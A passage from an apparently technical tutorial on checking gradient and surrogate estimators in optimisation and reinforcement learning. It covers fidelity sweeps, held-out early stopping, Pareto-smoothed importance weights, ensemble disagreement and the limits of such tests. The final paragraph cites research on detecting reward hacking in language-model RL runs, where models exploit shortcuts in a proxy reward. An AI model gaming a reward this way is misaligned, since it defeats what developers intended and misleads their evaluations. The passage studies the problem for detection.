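$$\eta\,\|\nabla J\|^2\left(1-\frac{L\eta}{2}\Big(1+\frac1{\text{SNR}}\Big)\right),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $L$ bounds how fast the gradient changes, and SNR is the squared length of the average gradient divided by the variance of the batch estimate. With $L=1$ and an SNR of 0.25, any step size below 0.4 should improve the objective on average. If it gets worse at smaller step sizes, noise alone can't be the reason. Either the gradient is biased or $L$ is too low.

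Small gains are hard to measure in practice. If an update should raise a success rate from 50% to 50.1%, detecting the gain at three standard errors takes about 4.5 million independent answers before the update and as many after it. If 100 updates should together add 10 percentage points, 450 answers before and 450 after are enough, but the check then covers all 100 updates and can't identify which one went wrong.

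Ilyas and colleagues applied the same idea to PPO and TRPO by plotting the surrogate and the true reward along each update's direction. Early in training the two matched fairly well. Later, at the usual sample sizes, steps that raised the surrogate often lowered the true reward. With far more samples, TRPO's surrogate matched the true reward much better, which suggests that noise was TRPO's main problem. PPO's steps still lowered the true reward, so PPO's surrogate itself was a poor guide. These results come from 2018 experiments on simulated robots and don't show how well surrogates work for language models.

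### Changing the fidelity

If no better estimator is available, engineers can make the existing one more accurate and see whether the trained result changes. They might double the horizon, the number of samples or the numerical precision, and train again with everything else unchanged. They need several random seeds at each setting, because otherwise ordinary variation between runs can look like an effect of the change.

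In the first section's example with $\xi$, where the correct answer is 1, four draws inside the loss give 0.80 and eight give 0.89. The change of 0.09 is close to the remaining error of 0.11. If the bias is known to shrink in inverse proportion to the number of draws, one can reduce it by doubling the second answer and subtracting the first, which gives 0.98.

This extrapolation works only if the error shrinks steadily, and with truncated gradients it may not. In the earlier example, a longer window changed the sign from right to wrong. An answer can also stay the same over a wide range of horizons and then change as the horizon grows further. In the two-parameter learning-rate example, someone who tested horizons of 10, 100 and 300 steps would have got the same wrong answer each time and had good reason to trust it.

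An estimator that perturbs the parameters and measures the change in the objective needs a perturbation of intermediate size. If the perturbation is too small, measurement error swamps the change, and if it is too large, the objective is no longer roughly linear over that distance. *Exploring the holographic entropy cone via reinforcement learning* (2026), a physics paper, compared such estimates with a gradient calculated by formula. Perturbations below 0.005 gave degraded estimates, while near 0.02 the cosine between the estimate and the calculated gradient exceeded 0.99. Testing both smaller and larger perturbations can find this range even when no formula is available.

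A fidelity sweep misses any error that the chosen setting doesn't affect. For instance, a sweep over step sizes or amounts of data would miss the straight-through estimator's error at a rounding threshold. A sweep over horizons, sample sizes or number formats would also miss the error in a reward that measures the wrong thing, because none of these settings corrects it.

### Measuring the true objective on held-out cases

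Early stopping doesn't require knowing how the optimiser works. The developer sets some cases aside, measures the true objective on them at regular intervals, and saves a checkpoint each time. When the score has clearly started to get worse, the developer ends the run and keeps the best checkpoint. The periodic PGD test in adversarial training is a check of this kind, but it uses a stronger attack to approximate the exact worst case.

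A measurement used to detect this divergence has to track the true objective. Reconstruction error failed for restricted Boltzmann machines because it didn't rise when the likelihood fell. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule doesn't require measuring the true reward, but it does need a valid upper bound on the angle between the proxy and true rewards.

A turn also has to be larger than the noise. A success rate near 50%, measured with one answer to each of 500 questions, has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent, the optimiser's curse will make the highest-scoring one appear about 4 points better than it is. Testing every checkpoint on the same questions reduces this effect, because the checkpoints then share part of the error.

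Wei and colleagues limited the problem in their mathematics runs by scoring the best checkpoints twice. Every 20 steps, they scored the model on four answers to each of 500 held-out questions. They then re-scored all checkpoints within two points of the best, using 16 answers per question, and evaluated the selected checkpoint on five separate benchmarks. In the robot tasks, where each evaluation used 4,096 trajectories, the best score from 500 evaluations was only about 0.0005 higher than the average of the last ten, on a scale from 0 to 1.

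Held-out stopping detects a run that improves and then gets worse, but not one that settles at a poor solution without passing a better one. In the error-floor example, the held-out score for the run that started at −5 would have improved and then levelled off, just as it would for a run that reached the minimum.

### The tail of the importance weights

When samples come from another distribution, their weights can help show whether the estimate is unreliable. The effective sample size can't reveal an infinite variance, so Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, examine the tail of the weights. Their method takes the largest $\min(S/5,\,3\sqrt S)$ of $S$ weights, which is 300 out of 10,000, and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to them, a flexible formula for tails with a shape parameter $k$. For positive $k$, the chance of a weight above $w$ eventually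 falls like $w^{-1/k}$, so the variance is finite only for $k$ below ½ and the mean only for $k$ below 1.

For example, suppose the target is an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and the samples come from an exponential distribution with a smaller mean $m$. A sample $x$ then has weight $m\,e^{(1/m-1)x}$, and the tail of these weights gives $k=1-m$.

| Mean of the sampling distribution | $k$ | Variance of the weights | In practice |
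|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | finite | ordinary weights work |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | infinite | usable after smoothing the largest weights |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | infinite | unreliable |

The boundary between the last two rows is 0.7, which Vehtari and colleagues chose from simulations. Smoothing replaces the largest weights with values expected from the fitted tail, which reduces the variance but adds some bias. Measuring the sample variance wouldn't reveal that the true variance is infinite, because every finite sample has a finite variance. Even a finite true variance can be hard to estimate. The weights in Jolly and Xavier's own estimator have a finite mean square if the pool holds at least twice as many candidates as the objective counts, but the sample estimate of that mean square has finite variance only if the pool holds at least four times as many.

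Vehtari and colleagues also recommend a second fit, to the weight multiplied by the quantity being estimated. The effective sample size doesn't take that quantity into account. For a policy gradient, the natural choice is to fit the weight times the length of each sample's gradient.

Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Yes, but Did It Work?*, used $k$ to test variational inference, a method that fits a simple distribution to a complicated one. They draw samples from the fitted distribution, weight them towards the target, and treat the fit as unreliable if $k$ exceeds 0.7. They advise against testing one parameter at a time, because a distribution that is too wide can have a small $k$. If the sampling mean in the example is 10 instead of 1, no weight exceeds 10 and $k$ stays below 0.7. But the unweighted samples give a mean ten times too high, and with weights the effective sample size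 is only 19% of the number drawn.

A more serious problem is a region that the samples never reach. Suppose half of the target's probability lies in such a region, and the samples are distributed in proportion to the target elsewhere. All the observed weights are then equal, the effective sample size is 100% of the actual sample size, and there is no tail to fit. The average weight can still reveal the problem if both distributions are normalised, as they are for language models. It should be 1, but here it would be about ½.

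The test can also raise false alarms. Yao and colleagues point out that a fitted distribution with a high $k$ may still have an accurate centre. *To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025), a comparison of methods for regression, found no clear relation between $k$ and relative prediction error, although higher values went with prediction intervals that were too wide. For language models, if the sampler can produce every token, every weight is bounded, so the variance is finite in theory. A high $k$ then describes only the sampled part of the tail, but it still indicates that a few answers may dominate the update.

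The test is more informative when it is repeated with increasingly accurate references. *An importance sampling approach for reliable and efficient inference* (2022) studies models based on differential equations, which a computer can solve only approximately. The method draws samples using a faster, less accurate solver, then weights them to match the results of a more accurate one. It then raises the accuracy of the second solver and checks whether $k$ settles. If $k$ keeps changing, the second solver wasn't accurate enough to serve as a reference.

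### Disagreement among fitted models

For a learned surrogate, engineers can fit several models from different random starts or different parts of the data, and compare their predictions at the point the optimiser has reached. Wide disagreement means the data don't determine the answer there. Engineers can then stop the optimiser, collect new data, or have it use the lowest prediction, as the ensemble method did in the design experiments. Because the optimiser follows gradients, it is better to compare the models' gradients as well as their predictions.

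Suppose several linear models are fitted to the earlier objective $x_1-10x_2^2$, with data only at $x_2=0$. If they start with different slopes in $x_2$, they keep them, because training on these data doesn't change those slopes. Their predictions agree on the data and differ elsewhere, which correctly warns that the estimate is unreliable away from the data. But if training includes a penalty on large weights, every model ends with a slope of 0 in $x_2$. At $x_2=1$ they all make the same prediction, which is 10 too high, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

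*Bridging SFT and RL* (2026) expresses the limit as a formula, in an analysis of language-model training with an ensemble of supervisors. If each of $m$ models has a shared bias $b$ and an independent bias with variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared bias of their average is

$$\|b\|^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{m}.$$

Suppose each model's bias has a shared part of 0.3 and an independent part with a standard deviation of 0.4. The expected squared bias is then 0.25 for one model and 0.10 for the average of 16. Adding more models can't bring it below 0.09, the square of the shared part. Disagreement between the models reflects only the independent part, so models that differ in kind and data source, not just in random seed, should give a better warning.

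### Limits that the tests share

A test result at one set of parameters may be out of date a few updates later. Wei and colleagues note that their measurements hold the policy and critic fixed and don't guarantee performance over many updates. In their runs on HalfCheetah, alignment fell during training for the PPO version that relied most on its critic. The earlier estimator with a bias of $-0.05\,\theta^3$ would pass any test at its starting point, where the bias is zero. The interval between tests also has to be shorter than the time a failure takes to develop, which was only 75 batches in one adversarial-training collapse. It helps to test a few steps ahead of the current parameters.

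A reference estimator may share much of the bias of the estimator it checks. If their biases are 0.25 and 0.30, their estimates differ by only 0.05 on average, however many samples both use. Agreement between two halves of a reference shows that its noise is low, but cannot reveal a bias from the simulator or reward that both halves use. The flat KL estimates before a reinforcement-learning collapse had this weakness, since they compared the trainer only with itself. A useful reference draws on a different source of information, such as a physical experiment or a small case that can be solved exactly. A symmetric small case may still hide the error, as the quadratic problems with a minimum at the origin did for independent subnetwork training.

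A test loses value once someone optimises against it, even without intending to cheat. If a developer tries 100 equally good settings and keeps the one with the highest score on 500 held-out questions, the winner's score will be about 5.6 percentage points too high on average, assuming independent errors. The remedy is to test the winner on a further set of cases that played no part in any choice.

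A diagnostic can also stop being useful evidence when engineers build it into training. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* reports that the direction of the weight updates changes much more in runs that exploit shortcuts in a proxy reward than in clean runs. The paper then restricts gradients to directions taken from clean training. This may prevent some failures, but the restriction itself keeps directional change small, so a small change is no longer evidence of a clean run. GradAlign similarly builds gradient alignment into adversarial training, and some of its runs still collapsed at a large perturbation radius. The researchers could detect the collapse because they tested with a stronger PGD attack that they hadn't used in training.
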